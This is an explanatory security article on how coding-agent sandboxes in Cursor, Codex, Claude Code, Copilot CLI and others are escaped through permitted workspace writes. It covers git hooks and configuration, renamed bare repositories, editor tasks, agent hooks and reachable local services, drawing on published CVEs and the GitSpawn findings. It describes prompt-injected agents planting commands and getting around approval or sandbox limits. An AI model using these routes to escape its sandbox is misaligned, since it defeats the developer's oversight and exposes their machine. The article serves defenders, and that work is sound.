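# How coding-agent sandboxes are bypassed through permitted file writes and local services, and how agents block it

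## What a command sandbox controls and what it leaves to other programs

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model read and edit a project's files and run shell commands, such as a build or a test suite, on the developer's own computer. OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor all work this way. The developer's computer usually also holds passwords, access keys and unrelated projects, so the makers of these agents restrict what the commands can reach. A command sandbox is a set of limits on the files, network and processes that an agent's shell commands can use. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits. The workspace is the project folder in which the agent may write.

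A command sandbox can work as designed and still leave the machine exposed. Other programs on the computer read files in the workspace, and some run code or follow instructions contained in them. Some programs also accept requests from any process that connects to them. In both cases, any harmful action happens in a program outside the sandbox.

Coding agents adopted sandboxes partly because asking a person for approval had become a less effective safeguard. Claude Code at first asked the user to approve each write, shell command and network connection. Users approved roughly 93% of those prompts, according to Anthropic figures reported by InfoQ (2026). Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that prompts fell 84% in the company's internal use after it introduced the sandbox, though that figure is little evidence of how many attacks the sandbox would stop. In Codex, according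 to OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation, the sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it.

### What the kernel checks

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel allows or refuses the request based on the rights of the process that made it. A sandbox adds restrictions to that process before the agent's command starts.

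On Linux, a process can use Landlock to restrict itself to a list of permitted actions. The restriction then applies to the thread that set it and to every child that thread later creates (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The process can add further restrictions but cannot remove existing ones. Inheritance matters because an agent's command usually starts other programs. A test runner, for example, starts compilers, which start other tools, and the same limits apply to all of them.

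The agents in this field build on four mechanisms:

- Seatbelt, part of macOS, confines a process according to a profile of permitted and forbidden operations.
- Bubblewrap, on Linux, starts a command in an empty view of the filesystem, to which the calling program adds only the folders that the command may see or change.
- Landlock, also on Linux, lets a process give up rights to files, network ports and some other resources.
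- Seccomp, again on Linux, filters system calls by their number and arguments, and child processes keep the filter.

None of these is a finished policy. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". According to Bubblewrap's README, the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments that the calling program passes. Two agents that use Bubblewrap can therefore protect very different things.

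Coding-agent sandboxes have similar policies in practice. Commands may write to the workspace and temporary folders and read widely, while the network is off or filtered. Codex's default mode allows reading files, editing within the workspace and running routine commands there. According to Anthropic's current documentation, sandboxed commands in Claude Code may write to the working directory, a temporary directory for each user and any directories the user adds. An earlier edition, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, describes default read access to the whole computer except certain denied directories, with the usual locations of SSH keys and cloud credentials readable unless the user blocks them. Claude Code allows no network domains at the start and prompts the user when a command first needs one.

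Broad read access is acceptable only while the sandbox blocks network access, because a command that can read a private key and reach any server can send the key out. Blocking the network also depends on restricting file writes, because a command that can change system files can use them to regain network access.

Codex applies its sandbox in the default permissions mode, but Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and several helper programs that Claude Code starts run with the user's full access.

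The kernel checks a system call when a process makes it, against the restrictions on that process. If a confined command writes a file in the workspace, the kernel compares the file's location with the rules and permits the write. The file does not inherit the command's restrictions, so when the developer's editor opens it an hour later, the kernel checks only the editor's rights, which are normally the developer's own.

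### Why a well-meant agent is an untrusted writer

This matters mainly because the material an agent reads while working can lead it to write things the developer did not want. Prompt injection is text in that material that steers the agent into following someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV that tells a recruiter's system to approve the application. The applicant has no access to the system and only has to write something that it will process.

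David C argues that prompt injection is hard to cure by comparing it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers could fix SQL injection by enforcing the distinction that databases make between instructions and data. A language model makes no such distinction and predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

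Coding agents badly need a command sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a Pillar Security report (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), lists project descriptions, bug reports, code comments, logs, web pages and the source of other people's libraries among the things they ordinarily read. Strangers can write to most of these, so a defender has to treat any file the agent produces as one an outsider may have dictated, even when the developer's request was harmless and the model tried to carry it out faithfully.

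Anthropic's October 2025 claim that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" is too strong, because it covers only what confined commands can do directly, not what other programs do when they later read those commands' output. In later documentation, Anthropic calls sandboxing a way to reduce risk that "is not a complete isolation boundary" and warns that broad write access can lead to code running "in different security contexts".

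### Handoff: another program obeys the file

A handoff is a file written inside the sandbox that a program outside it later runs or acts on. Most handoffs are ordinary and useful. For example, an agent asked to make a project's indentation consistent might record the chosen width in a formatting file that the developer's editor reads.

| Time | Process that acts | Whose rights it has | What the kernel checks |
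|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent's shell command | The developer's, cut down by the sandbox | May this process write the formatting file? The file lies in the workspace, so yes. |
| 10:20 | The developer's editor | The developer's, in full | May the editor read the formatting file? Yes. |
| 10:21 | The developer's editor | The developer's, in full | May the editor save the source file with the new indentation? Yes. |

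The kernel decides each request correctly. But between 10:00 and 10:20 the agent's choice of indentation width passed from a process with few rights to one with many, and no system call corresponds to that transfer. An indentation width can do little damage. Some project files, however, name a program for the editor to start. In that case, the kernel would again permit a write and a read, and the program would then start with the developer's full rights.

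A defender can still act in two places: the sandbox and the program that reads the file. The sandbox can make particular files in the workspace read-only. The program can refuse to use the file, ask the developer for approval first, or run any command the file specifies under the same limits as the agent.

### Delegation: another program acts on request

In delegation, a program inside the sandbox sends a request to a local service, which acts with its own rights. A local service is a program already running on the same machine that accepts requests from other programs. Many local services listen on a Unix socket, a connection point that usually has a file name and lets programs on the same machine exchange data.

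Claude Code's network filter is a deliberate and harmless case. Sandboxed commands have no direct route to the internet. As Anthropic describes the design, they connect through a Unix socket to a proxy, an intermediary program that runs outside the sandbox and enforces the list of permitted domains. A command that downloads a library from an approved site goes through these steps:

| Step | Process that acts | Whose rights it has | What the kernel checks |
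|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's shell command | The developer's, cut down by the sandbox | May this process connect to the proxy's socket? The policy allows it. |
| 2 | The proxy | Its own, including internet access | Nothing about the domain. The proxy itself compares the requested name with its list. |
| 3 | The proxy | Its own, including internet access | May the proxy connect to the site? Yes. |
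| 4 | The agent's shell command | The developer's, cut down by the sandbox | May this process receive data over the connection it already has? Yes. |

The arrangement's security depends on step 2, where the kernel does not decide what is allowed. It works because Anthropic wrote the proxy to handle untrusted clients. Many local services were not designed for such clients. According to Bubblewrap's README, if the sandbox contains a socket for D-Bus, the message system Linux programs use to communicate, a confined process can use it to have systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines, execute commands. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the socket for Docker, which runs containers.

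Blocking this route requires either keeping the confined command from reaching the service or putting a filter between them that parses the requests. Restricting the command's file access won't block the route if the command can still reach the socket, because the service opens any files itself.

### The confused deputy

The pattern behind delegation is much older than language models. Hardy named it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had a special licence to write in its home directory, where it kept statistics on language use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence,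 and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the user and another from the licence, and when it asked to open a file, it could not specify which one applied. A local service that takes requests from a sandboxed command is in much the same position. The command and the developer's terminal usually run under the same user account, so a service that checks only the account cannot tell them apart.

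Hardy also found the obvious fixes poor. The compiler could check for the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to extend the check whenever a new one appeared. Defenders who keep lists of dangerous files in a workspace have to update them for the same reason. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing records without already having one.

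David C extends the term to the language model itself, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". On that view, a delegation attack on a coding agent involves two deputies. The model acts for a stranger using the access the developer gave it, and the local service then acts for the model using access the sandbox had withheld from it. Designers can fix the local service by conventional means, but David C expects that they can only reduce the risk from the model.

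### Faults in the sandbox, and Pillar's seven findings

A true sandbox fault, unlike handoff or delegation, is an error in how the sandbox draws or enforces its boundary. Cursor versions before 3.0 had such a fault, CVE-2026-50548. An agent could set a command's working directory to a location outside the workspace, and Cursor would then make that location writable. The CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) rates the fault 9.3 out of 10. A sandbox's maker can fix such a fault in the sandbox alone, but fixing handoff or delegation may require changes to an editor, version-control tool or container service that someone else maintains.

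Several cases in the following sections come from Pillar's series, which began on 20 July 2026. Cohen and colleagues present seven findings in four products: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity (Google's agent-based code editor). They sort the findings into four failure modes.

The first problem is a denylist policy, which permits every operation its designers didn't think to forbid. Pillar found one in Antigravity on macOS, where some forgotten operating system features allowed execution outside the sandbox. The second is project configuration that acts as executable code and is run by a program outside the sandbox. The third is approving commands from a "safe" list by name alone, ignoring arguments that change what they do. The fourth is a privileged local service that a sandboxed command can still reach.

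Only two of the four match the routes described above. Configuration that runs as code is handoff, and it accounts for four of the seven findings. The reachable service is delegation, and it accounts for one finding, which affected three products. The denylist in Antigravity seems closer to a fault in the sandbox's own policy, and the "safe" command list in Codex seems closer to a fault in deciding which commands may run without a person's approval. So the report's summary, that in almost every case the agent didn't need to break the sandbox directly, is fair only on a generous reading of "directly".

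Pillar sells a product that records what an agent wrote and which program outside the sandbox then read it, so it has a commercial interest in its report's argument that defenders need such records. The individual findings have support beyond the company's word, since Pillar lists five of the seven as fixed and names published advisories for three of those. Its sweeping conclusion, that an agent able to write other programs' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place", is less well supported, because a sandbox that stops a command from changing the developer's login files or contacting an unknown server still blocks two simple attacks.

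Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, arguing that an attacker would first need social engineering or a developer who trusts a repository containing injected instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google had not patched either flaw. Google is right that the attack has this precondition, but opening other people's repositories is a large part of what developers use these tools for, so I would not rely much on it as a defence.

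## Git hooks and repository configuration

Almost every project that a coding agent works on is a git repository. Git, the program most developers use to record a project's history, stores that history and the project's git settings in a folder called `.git` inside the project. The folder is therefore in the workspace, where the agent may write, and some of its files are programs that git runs or settings that name programs for git to run. Unless the sandbox protects those files, an agent has a handoff available in nearly every project, whatever its programming language.

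### Three ways a file makes git start a program

A git hook is a script that git runs automatically at a set point, such as before a commit. Teams use hooks to check formatting or run quick tests. Git looks for hooks under fixed names in `.git/hooks`, unless the `core.hooksPath` setting points to another folder.

Settings can also start programs directly. Most entries in `.git/config`, the repository's settings file, are plain values, but some name a helper program. One such helper reports which files have changed, so that git doesn't have to search a large project itself. Others compare two versions of a file or convert a file before git stores it. OSV's *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf* (2026), the advisory for a flaw in GitHub's Copilot CLI, counts more than 15 settings that can specify a command. Many of these helpers run without a commit. Heaton's *The repo someone sent you can run code before you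 read it* (2026) explains that git starts the change-reporting helper whenever it refreshes its index, the list of files it tracks, so asking git which files have changed is enough to run the helper.

When git starts, it works out which repository it is in by looking for a `.git` folder in the current folder and then in the folders above. It also accepts a folder that has the right contents itself, whatever the folder's name. According to *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026), those contents are a file called `HEAD` and two folders with set names. Developers call a repository without working files a bare repository, and servers commonly store projects in this form. Once git accepts a folder as a repository, it applies the settings it finds there.

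| What the workspace contains | What makes git act on it | Who usually triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| A hook | A commit, a change of branch or another set event | The developer, or the agent when it commits |
| A setting that names a helper | Often only a status check | An editor or agent program that calls git in the background |
| A repository in an unexpected folder | A git command run in that folder or below it | An editor scanning for repositories, or an agent working in a subfolder |

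A git hook runs under the sandbox's limits when the agent commits from inside the sandbox, and with the developer's full rights when the developer commits from an ordinary terminal. Editors normally run git with those full rights too, and they do so repeatedly in the background, without anyone typing a command, to mark changed files and show the current branch. A setting that a status check triggers is therefore more dangerous in practice than a hook that runs only on a commit.

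### Cursor's first fix

Before version 2.5, Cursor's sandbox let the agent's commands write to git's hooks and settings. GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), a public record of CVE-2026-26268, describes how a prompt injection could lead the agent to plant a command in these files. Git would then run that command outside the sandbox the next time something triggered it. VPNCentral's *Cursor AI coding agent flaw lets malicious repositories run code* credits researchers at the security company Novee with the discovery. Cursor published its advisory in February 2026.

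According to the record, the attack needs no user interaction. That is right in the sense that nobody has to approve anything or click on a warning. Something still has to run git, but that happens all day on a developer's machine.

The flaw was published with a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, which assumes a complex attack by someone who already has high privileges. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.9, assuming low complexity and low privileges. Both assessments rate the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. The lower score seems hard to justify if the record's account of prompt injection is right, since the attacker may only need to write text that the agent reads. However, that text still has to steer the model successfully, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation when the record appeared.

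In version 2.5, Cursor fixed the flaw that the record describes, which let the agent change the hooks or settings in the project's own `.git` folder.

### Why a renamed repository got past it

A few months later, Pillar Security reported another way to reach the same result. Cohen and colleagues describe git metadata that lay outside the paths Cursor's sandbox rules covered. Cursor's git extension, which runs outside the sandbox, found the metadata and ran the helper named in its settings. Cursor patched this in version 3.0.0, and the finding was still waiting for a CVE number when Pillar published its overview in July 2026.

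The earlier fix could not have caught it, because the sandbox identifies a repository by comparing the path of each write with a list of names, while git looks at what a folder contains.

| Cursor version | Where the agent writes | What the sandbox does | What git does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.5 | Hooks or settings in `.git` | Allows the write | Runs the program they supply or name |
| 2.5, before the 3.0.0 fix | The same files in `.git` | Refuses the write | Finds nothing new to run |
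| 2.5, before the 3.0.0 fix | Equivalent files in a folder with another name | Allows the write, because no rule names that folder | Accepts the folder as a repository and runs the helper its settings name |

Adding more names to the list would not have helped much, since the agent chooses the folder's name. The kernel handles each write in the last row as an ordinary file write in an ordinary part of the workspace. The files function as a repository only when git reads them together.

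Commey treats this as one instance of a wider fault in agent security, in which a check approves a name, such as a path, and another program later decides what that name, or a different one, refers to. Letter case causes the same problem because macOS's default filesystem treats `.git` and `.GIT` as the same folder. A rule that distinguishes them can miss a write that git will later find. Commey's experimental system, ZTAC, therefore refuses direct writes to `.git` in any mix of upper and lower case.

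### What Cursor's sandbox protects now

Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, part of the product's current documentation, lists paths that stay write-protected whatever the user or project configures:

- the hooks folder `.git/hooks`, the settings file `.git/config` and `.git/info/attributes`;
- everything in `.vscode`, and `.code-workspace`;
- JSON files in `.cursor` and `.claude`, including those in subfolders, and `.cursor/.workspace-trusted`;
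- `.cursorignore`, which can hide files from the agent.

Cursor leaves five subfolders of `.cursor` writable: `rules`, `commands`, `worktrees`, `skills` and `agents`.

Cursor's list includes the attributes file because git can choose a helper for each file. The attributes file assigns a labeled helper to certain files, and the settings file, `.git/config`, defines the command for that label. A project can also have a `.gitattributes` file outside `.git`, which Cursor's list does not mention. An agent that can write only `.gitattributes` can assign a label but cannot define its command, so protecting `.git/config` blocks the more important step, at least for that repository.

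Every git entry on the list begins with `.git`, and none covers a repository under another name, so the list alone does not explain how version 3.0.0 fixed the issue Pillar found. The fix may be in the editor's git extension or in another part of the sandbox. A company that relies on Cursor should ask which, because a fix in the extension would not cover the developer's own terminal.

The protection also applies only while commands run in the sandbox. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a Run Everything mode that runs them outside it. In the recommended Auto-review mode, the agent can rerun a command outside the sandbox if a sandbox restriction made it fail, and a classifier based on a small language model reviews the rerun. Cursor warns that this classifier can allow a call that the user would have blocked. So if the sandbox blocks a write to `.git/config`, the agent may retry it outside the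 sandbox, and the classifier then decides whether to allow it.

### Copilot CLI and the repository inside the repository

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, had a flaw that also involved repository discovery. An attacker could place a bare repository in a project subfolder before the agent started, and git would apply that repository's settings when the agent ran a routine git command there. According to OSV, some of the agent's search tools could also trigger this, because they may call git in subfolders. The attack did not require the agent to follow a planted instruction, so resisting prompt injection would not have prevented it.

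According to OSV, the nested repository can arrive through a pull request (a proposed change to someone else's project), a compromised dependency or a cloned project. Git copies a bare repository along with everything else if its directory isn't named `.git`, because it treats the files inside as normal project content.

GitHub fixed CVE-2026-45033 by making Copilot CLI pass git a setting with each call. The setting stops git from using a bare repository unless the caller has named it explicitly, and it overrides the settings in any file, so a hostile repository cannot turn it off. GitHub rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10. One line of the advisory lists the affected versions as those before 1.0.42, but its package data, its upgrade advice and NVD's *CVE-2026-45033 Detail* all put the fix in 1.0.43, so that is the version to require.

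### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight findings in seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Qwen Code, Goose, Grok Build and Hermes Agent. In each case, the project's own `.git/config` names a command, and the agent's program causes git to run it on the developer's machine. According to Heaton, this happens so early because a terminal agent calls git at startup to learn the current branch and what has changed, and those calls refresh the index.

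The agent's own program makes the startup calls with the developer's permissions, before the model has requested any shell command, so the command sandbox is not involved. Codex keeps `.git` read-only for its sandboxed commands, but that could not prevent the attack when the hostile setting was already in the folder.

Heaton reports that the startup calls also came before other safeguards. On Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user had accepted the prompt asking whether to trust the folder. Such a prompt can only protect the user if the program waits for the answer before calling git. On Qwen Code, the command ran before the user had logged in, and on Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke.

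Vendors' responses differed. OpenAI published three CVEs for this class of flaw in Codex. It wrote, as Heaton quotes it, that the helper "runs outside Codex's command sandbox and without a user-approval prompt". According to paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026), the code-quality company Sonar found the problem in Claude Code in April, Anthropic fixed it, it returned in June, and a second path was still open on the day Manifold published. Two days later, Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026) counted four of the eight findings as unpatched.

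According to paddo, five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates, so the vendors had probably already heard of most of these flaws from someone else. The problem is also older than coding agents. By paddo's account, Microsoft fixed it in its editor VS Code in 2021. The makers of terminal agents rebuilt the editor's background git call without the protections added later.

GitSpawn only works if the victim receives the whole repository folder, for instance as a zip file or on a shared drive, the two examples Heaton gives. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026), which discloses a related flaw, notes that an ordinary clone over the network doesn't copy the sender's `.git/config`. But if the sandbox leaves `.git/config` writable, an agent that has read hostile content could add the setting itself, and the startup call of the next session would then run it.

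grith, a company that sells a security proxy for coding agents, tested one hostile settings file against three configurations of git 2.43.0. With git's normal behaviour the command ran. It also ran with the bare-repository setting on which GitHub's fix depends, which git has offered since 2022. When the caller blanked the setting that names the change-reporting helper, as Claude Code does on every call, the command did not run. grith has a product to sell, but its result follows from how git works. The bare-repository setting affects which folders git will accept by itself, and in GitSpawn the hostile file sits in the project's normal `.git` folder, which git is supposed to accept.

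### How the remedies compare

The cases involve three different situations, and no single remedy handles all of them equally well.

| Remedy | The agent writes into `.git` | The agent builds a repository under another name | The project arrives with hostile settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only git metadata | Stops it | Misses it if the rule goes by folder name | No effect |
| Approval for writing a `HEAD` file | No effect | Stops it unless the reviewer consents | No effect |
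| Fixed settings on each git call | Stops the helpers it covers, in that program's calls | The same | The same |
| Editor's git calls inside the sandbox | Limits what the helper can do | The same | The same |

### Read-only metadata and the price of a commit

Agents differ in how much of the metadata they lock. Cursor locks the files that can start programs and leaves the rest of `.git` writable, so a sandboxed agent can still stage changes and commit. A small drawback is that commands that add a remote or set up a branch to track one fail in the sandbox, because they need to write to `.git/config`. Snowflake's Cortex Code CLI likewise protects the hooks folder by its usual name, according to *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*.

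The code editor Zed goes further and makes all git metadata read-only for sandboxed commands, including the index and branch records. No write permission the user grants overrides this, not even permission to write anywhere else on the disk. This rule is stronger because it doesn't depend on a complete list of the dangerous files in `.git`. But an agent cannot complete a commit inside this sandbox, because a commit has to change the index and branch records.

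The remaining option is to run the command without the sandbox, which Zed allows if the developer approves. The approval can cover one action, the rest of the conversation, or all future use. A commit approved this way runs any hooks in the repository with full rights, so it matters that the agent could not have written those hooks earlier. The strict rule ensures this for the main repository. Permanent approval to run without the sandbox would let the agent do far more than commit.

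Commey's ZTAC lets an agent stage changes freely but requires a reviewer's approval before each commit. Commey found that an early version of ZTAC did not record which contents the reviewer had seen, so an agent could stage a typo fix, get approval, then stage a backdoor and commit it with the same approval. Commey fixed this by tying the approval to the state of the repository, including the index, so that any later change cancels it. Approvals also expire after ten minutes and work only once. ZTAC refuses the forms of the commit command that take files directly from the project folder, because their contents could change after the review.

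All this makes approval more reliable, but it adds another interruption to every commit. Since users of Claude Code accepted nearly all of its prompts, a developer who commits twenty times a day seems unlikely to read every request carefully.

Zed's stricter rule locks the main `.git` folder but leaves other repositories in the project unprotected. Zed's documentation acknowledges that the agent can create a submodule, a repository inside the repository, and completely control its metadata. If the developer later runs git commands there, git may run a helper from that metadata outside the sandbox. Pillar found a similar problem in Cursor.

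### A rule on the file that makes a repository

Commey's ZTAC asks for approval whenever an agent tries to write a file named `HEAD` anywhere in the workspace, because git doesn't recognize a folder as a repository without one. If a script started by the agent tries to write the file, the kernel blocks it, because a running script can't request approval.

The rule works whatever the agent names the folder, and would have caught a new repository of the kind that Cursor's path rules missed. But it also triggers a prompt whenever an agent has a good reason to create a repository. Tests for tools that work with git often create them. Under ZTAC, a test suite that builds temporary repositories in the workspace would simply fail.

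A rule on writing `HEAD` is also harder to enforce on Linux. Landlock, one of the kernel mechanisms agents use there, grants access to whole folder trees and cannot exclude every file with a certain name within a tree. Commey suggests showing the command a view of the workspace without the protected files, or having a supervisor decide while the command runs. ZTAC exists only for macOS. A rule on writing `HEAD` also does not protect against a repository that was already in the project, and ZTAC's threat model excludes existing files that developer tools execute independently of the agent.

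### Fixed settings on every git call

A program can override dangerous git settings every time it calls git, as Copilot CLI and Claude Code do. Of the remedies here, this probably takes a vendor the least work. It works regardless of who wrote the configuration file, so it helps against GitSpawn, where rules on the agent's writes come too late.

When Claude Code ignores a hostile git setting, it protects only its own git calls, and the developer's terminal or a second editor may still apply the setting. Even Claude Code's own calls may not be fully protected, because the vendor has to find every setting that can start a command. GitLab found that makers of coding agents tend to block only the setting behind their own last incident. A fixed list cannot cover some helpers, because the repository chooses their names. GitLab advises developers of these tools to override every relevant setting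 on each call, or to avoid the parts of git that transform file contents.

ZTAC sets 14 git settings to fixed values and specifies which repository to use, so git never searches for one. It ignores the developer's global git settings and disables features including hooks, credential helpers and network protocols. An agent in ZTAC therefore cannot use git to fetch other people's changes or publish its own. Developers who use hooks to check their commits would also lose those checks.

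Disabling git features can also break git by accident. Commey tried to disable external comparison programs by setting their name to an empty value, which made git try to execute an empty command every time it compared text files. The initial tests missed this because they only requested summary statistics.

None of these settings matter if the editor starts the wrong program. The security company Mindgard reported that Cursor on Windows could run a malicious file named `git.exe` from the project folder instead of the real git. In an August 2026 update to *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor said that its editor now locates git itself and starts it from a validated full path. It also recommends Workspace Trust, which opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode, for customers who expect to handle malicious repositories. The user or the employer has to enable it.

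### Running the editor's git calls in the sandbox

Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same policy as the agent's own commands where possible. For git, that would mean confining the git commands the editor runs in the background. If the editor then started a helper nobody had thought to forbid, the kernel would still prevent the helper from changing files outside the workspace or contacting an unknown server.

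ZTAC runs all the git commands an agent requests in this way. Its kernel rules block git from starting programs outside the folder of approved git tools, which stops the repository-labelled helpers that ZTAC's 14 fixed settings cannot cover. Programs that Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC, a delay few people would notice in a status check.

Compatibility is the larger problem. Besides checking status, an editor's git client fetches and publishes changes, which requires the network and often the developer's keys, and some teams' hooks run whole test suites. A vendor could tightly confine the background checks, which nobody watches, and give wider rights to actions the developer starts by hand. However, a planted hook would still run with those wider rights when the developer commits. Zed's documentation says that its sandbox currently has no effect on the built-in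 git client or the regular terminal, so Zed does not yet confine even the background checks.

Giving the agent a separate copy of the project avoids some of these compromises. Docker's product for coding agents runs each agent in a small virtual machine, but by default the agent works on the same project files as the developer. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”* reports Docker's warning that hooks in the shared folder therefore remain active on the developer's machine and don't appear in `git diff`. Docker also has an option to give the agent its own clone. If the developer then brings back only commits, the hooks and settings in the clone's `.git` folder stay behind. A commit can still include a nested bare repository, as the Copilot CLI advisory shows, so someone has to review what the agent committed before running git in the project's subfolders.

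## Editor settings, editor tasks and agent hooks

Like git, code editors and coding agents run commands named in a project's files, because they keep part of their configuration in the project folder, where a team can share it. If an agent can write to that configuration, it can hand off a command for the editor or coding agent to run without using git.

### Project settings that start programs

Four kinds of entry in a project's configuration commonly start programs.

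| Entry in the project | Ordinary purpose | When the program starts |
|---|---|---|
| An editor setting that contains a program's path | Choosing the tool that checks code for mistakes | When the editor next needs that tool |
| An editor task | Storing a build or test command | When the developer picks the task or, for an automatic task, when the folder opens |
| An agent hook | Formatting each edited file, or checking a command before it runs | At the moment given in the hook's configuration |
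| A tool-server entry | Giving the agent extra tools, such as access to a database | When the agent's program connects to the server |

Microsoft's editor VS Code stores a project's settings and tasks in a folder called `.vscode`. According to *Workspace Trust* in the VS Code documentation, tasks are committed with a repository's source code, so everyone who clones the repository receives them, including any malicious ones.

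Agent hooks are a newer feature, which Claude Code's *Automate actions with hooks* defines as shell commands that run at specific points in the agent's lifecycle, whether or not the model would have chosen to run them. Cursor's *Hooks* lists more than a dozen such points, including the start of a session, before and after a shell command, and the end of the agent's work. Developers use hooks to run formatters, look for leaked passwords and block risky database changes. An agent that can rewrite a project's hook file could add its own command or remove a check meant to restrain it. Companies can keep the agent from removing their checks by putting them in Cursor's system-wide hook file, which is outside the workspace.

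Tool servers usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Many run on the developer's machine, and the project's configuration then contains the command that starts them. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* groups tasks, hooks and MCP server commands as "executable configuration" and advises users to check all of it before trusting a project.

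### What workspace trust decides

Workspace trust is a feature that prompts the user to decide whether code in a folder may run. VS Code has had it since version 1.57, in 2021. Until the user trusts the folder, the editor stays in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, AI agents, many extensions and the settings that could start a program. The user can still read and edit the files. Restricted Mode cannot stop a malicious extension.

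Visual Studio Code's blog post *Workspace Trust* (2021) says the team behind the feature first tried to ask users whether they trusted a folder as late and as quietly as possible. The team ended up with a large dialog that appeared for every new folder. Five years later, Microsoft moved back towards the original idea. GitHub (2026) reports that in the June 2026 releases, users can browse a new folder safely first and trust it when they are ready. The current documentation confirms that new folders open in Restricted Mode, with a banner instead of the dialog.

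The change came after attacks that the dialog had failed to stop. In January 2026, the security team Jamf Threat Labs described attacks that began with a fake job interview or technical assignment, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026). The victim cloned a repository, opened it in VS Code and agreed to trust its author. The editor then processed the project's task file, which contained the attacker's commands.

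Daniel Imms, a VS Code developer, answered critics in an online discussion of the Jamf report. He argued that workspace trust was the protection against this attack and that the victims had clicked through it. He thought switching off automatic tasks would not be enough, because extensions can also run code in a trusted folder. His team nevertheless planned to change the default for tasks in version 1.109. Other participants said that the warning read like boilerplate, and one said that after years of using the editor they still did not know precisely what Restricted Mode was. Imms is right that the victims saw a prompt, but they had just been told to open the project for a job application, and the prompt could not show whether this folder contained anything dangerous.

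Zed's *Worktree Trust* describes a similar restricted mode, which also blocks language servers (background programs that analyse code) and tool servers. Claude Code and Cursor's terminal agent ask the user about trust when they start in a new folder. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a review published by the security company NCC Group, reports that Cursor's editor does not ask by default. Cursor's documentation says that project hooks run only in a trusted workspace, but this gives little protection by default because the editor treats every folder as trusted.

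### Why trust also covers later files

VS Code disables agents in Restricted Mode. This is sensible because an unfamiliar project may contain text meant to steer the agent. It also means the user has already trusted the folder when the agent writes its first file there.

The editor records that decision for the whole folder and its subfolders, so a user who trusts a parent folder trusts every project under it, including projects added later. Imms described keeping one trusted folder for repositories he considers safe and another folder where he decides case by case. Trusting a parent folder avoids many prompts, but the decision does not depend on what the files contain.

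Suppose a developer reads through a new project on Monday, finds no tasks or hooks, and trusts the folder. On Tuesday the agent reads a bug report from a stranger, follows an instruction hidden in it and writes a task file. When the developer reopens the project on Wednesday, the folder is still trusted, so workspace trust doesn't block the new task. If the task runs automatically, it runs with the developer's full rights. The developer reasonably trusted the files other people had written, but was never asked whether to trust the one the agent added.

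This problem differs from the Jamf attacks, and Imms's advice not to trust things carelessly does not solve it. He acknowledged this for text-only repositories, saying that a malicious one could now be "as innocuous as a plain text prompt injection attack hidden in a markdown file". Careful users can check a project for suspicious tasks before they trust it, but they are much less likely to notice a sentence in its documentation that will later lead an agent to create one.

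Tool servers have the same weakness. In VS Code, server entries in a project's configuration inherit the folder's trust and can start without a separate prompt. The documentation tells users to review these entries, "including changes made by others", before trusting a repository, but an agent makes its changes after that review.

An editor could ask the user again whenever a file that can start a program changes. Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend requiring explicit approval when an agent creates or modifies automation that runs outside its sandbox. They also suggest that buyers ask vendors whether a product can distinguish the user's files from the agent's. A record of which files the agent created would let an editor ask about the agent's task file without interrupting a developer who had just written one by hand. The record would have to include files the agent created through shell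 commands and scripts, not only those it created with its editing tool.

### Cursor and another agent's hooks

Before version 3.0.0, Cursor's desktop editor ran hook commands from `.claude/settings.local.json`, a Claude Code settings file, without asking for separate approval (CVE-2026-48124). Either a malicious project or a file the agent created could supply the hook, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026).

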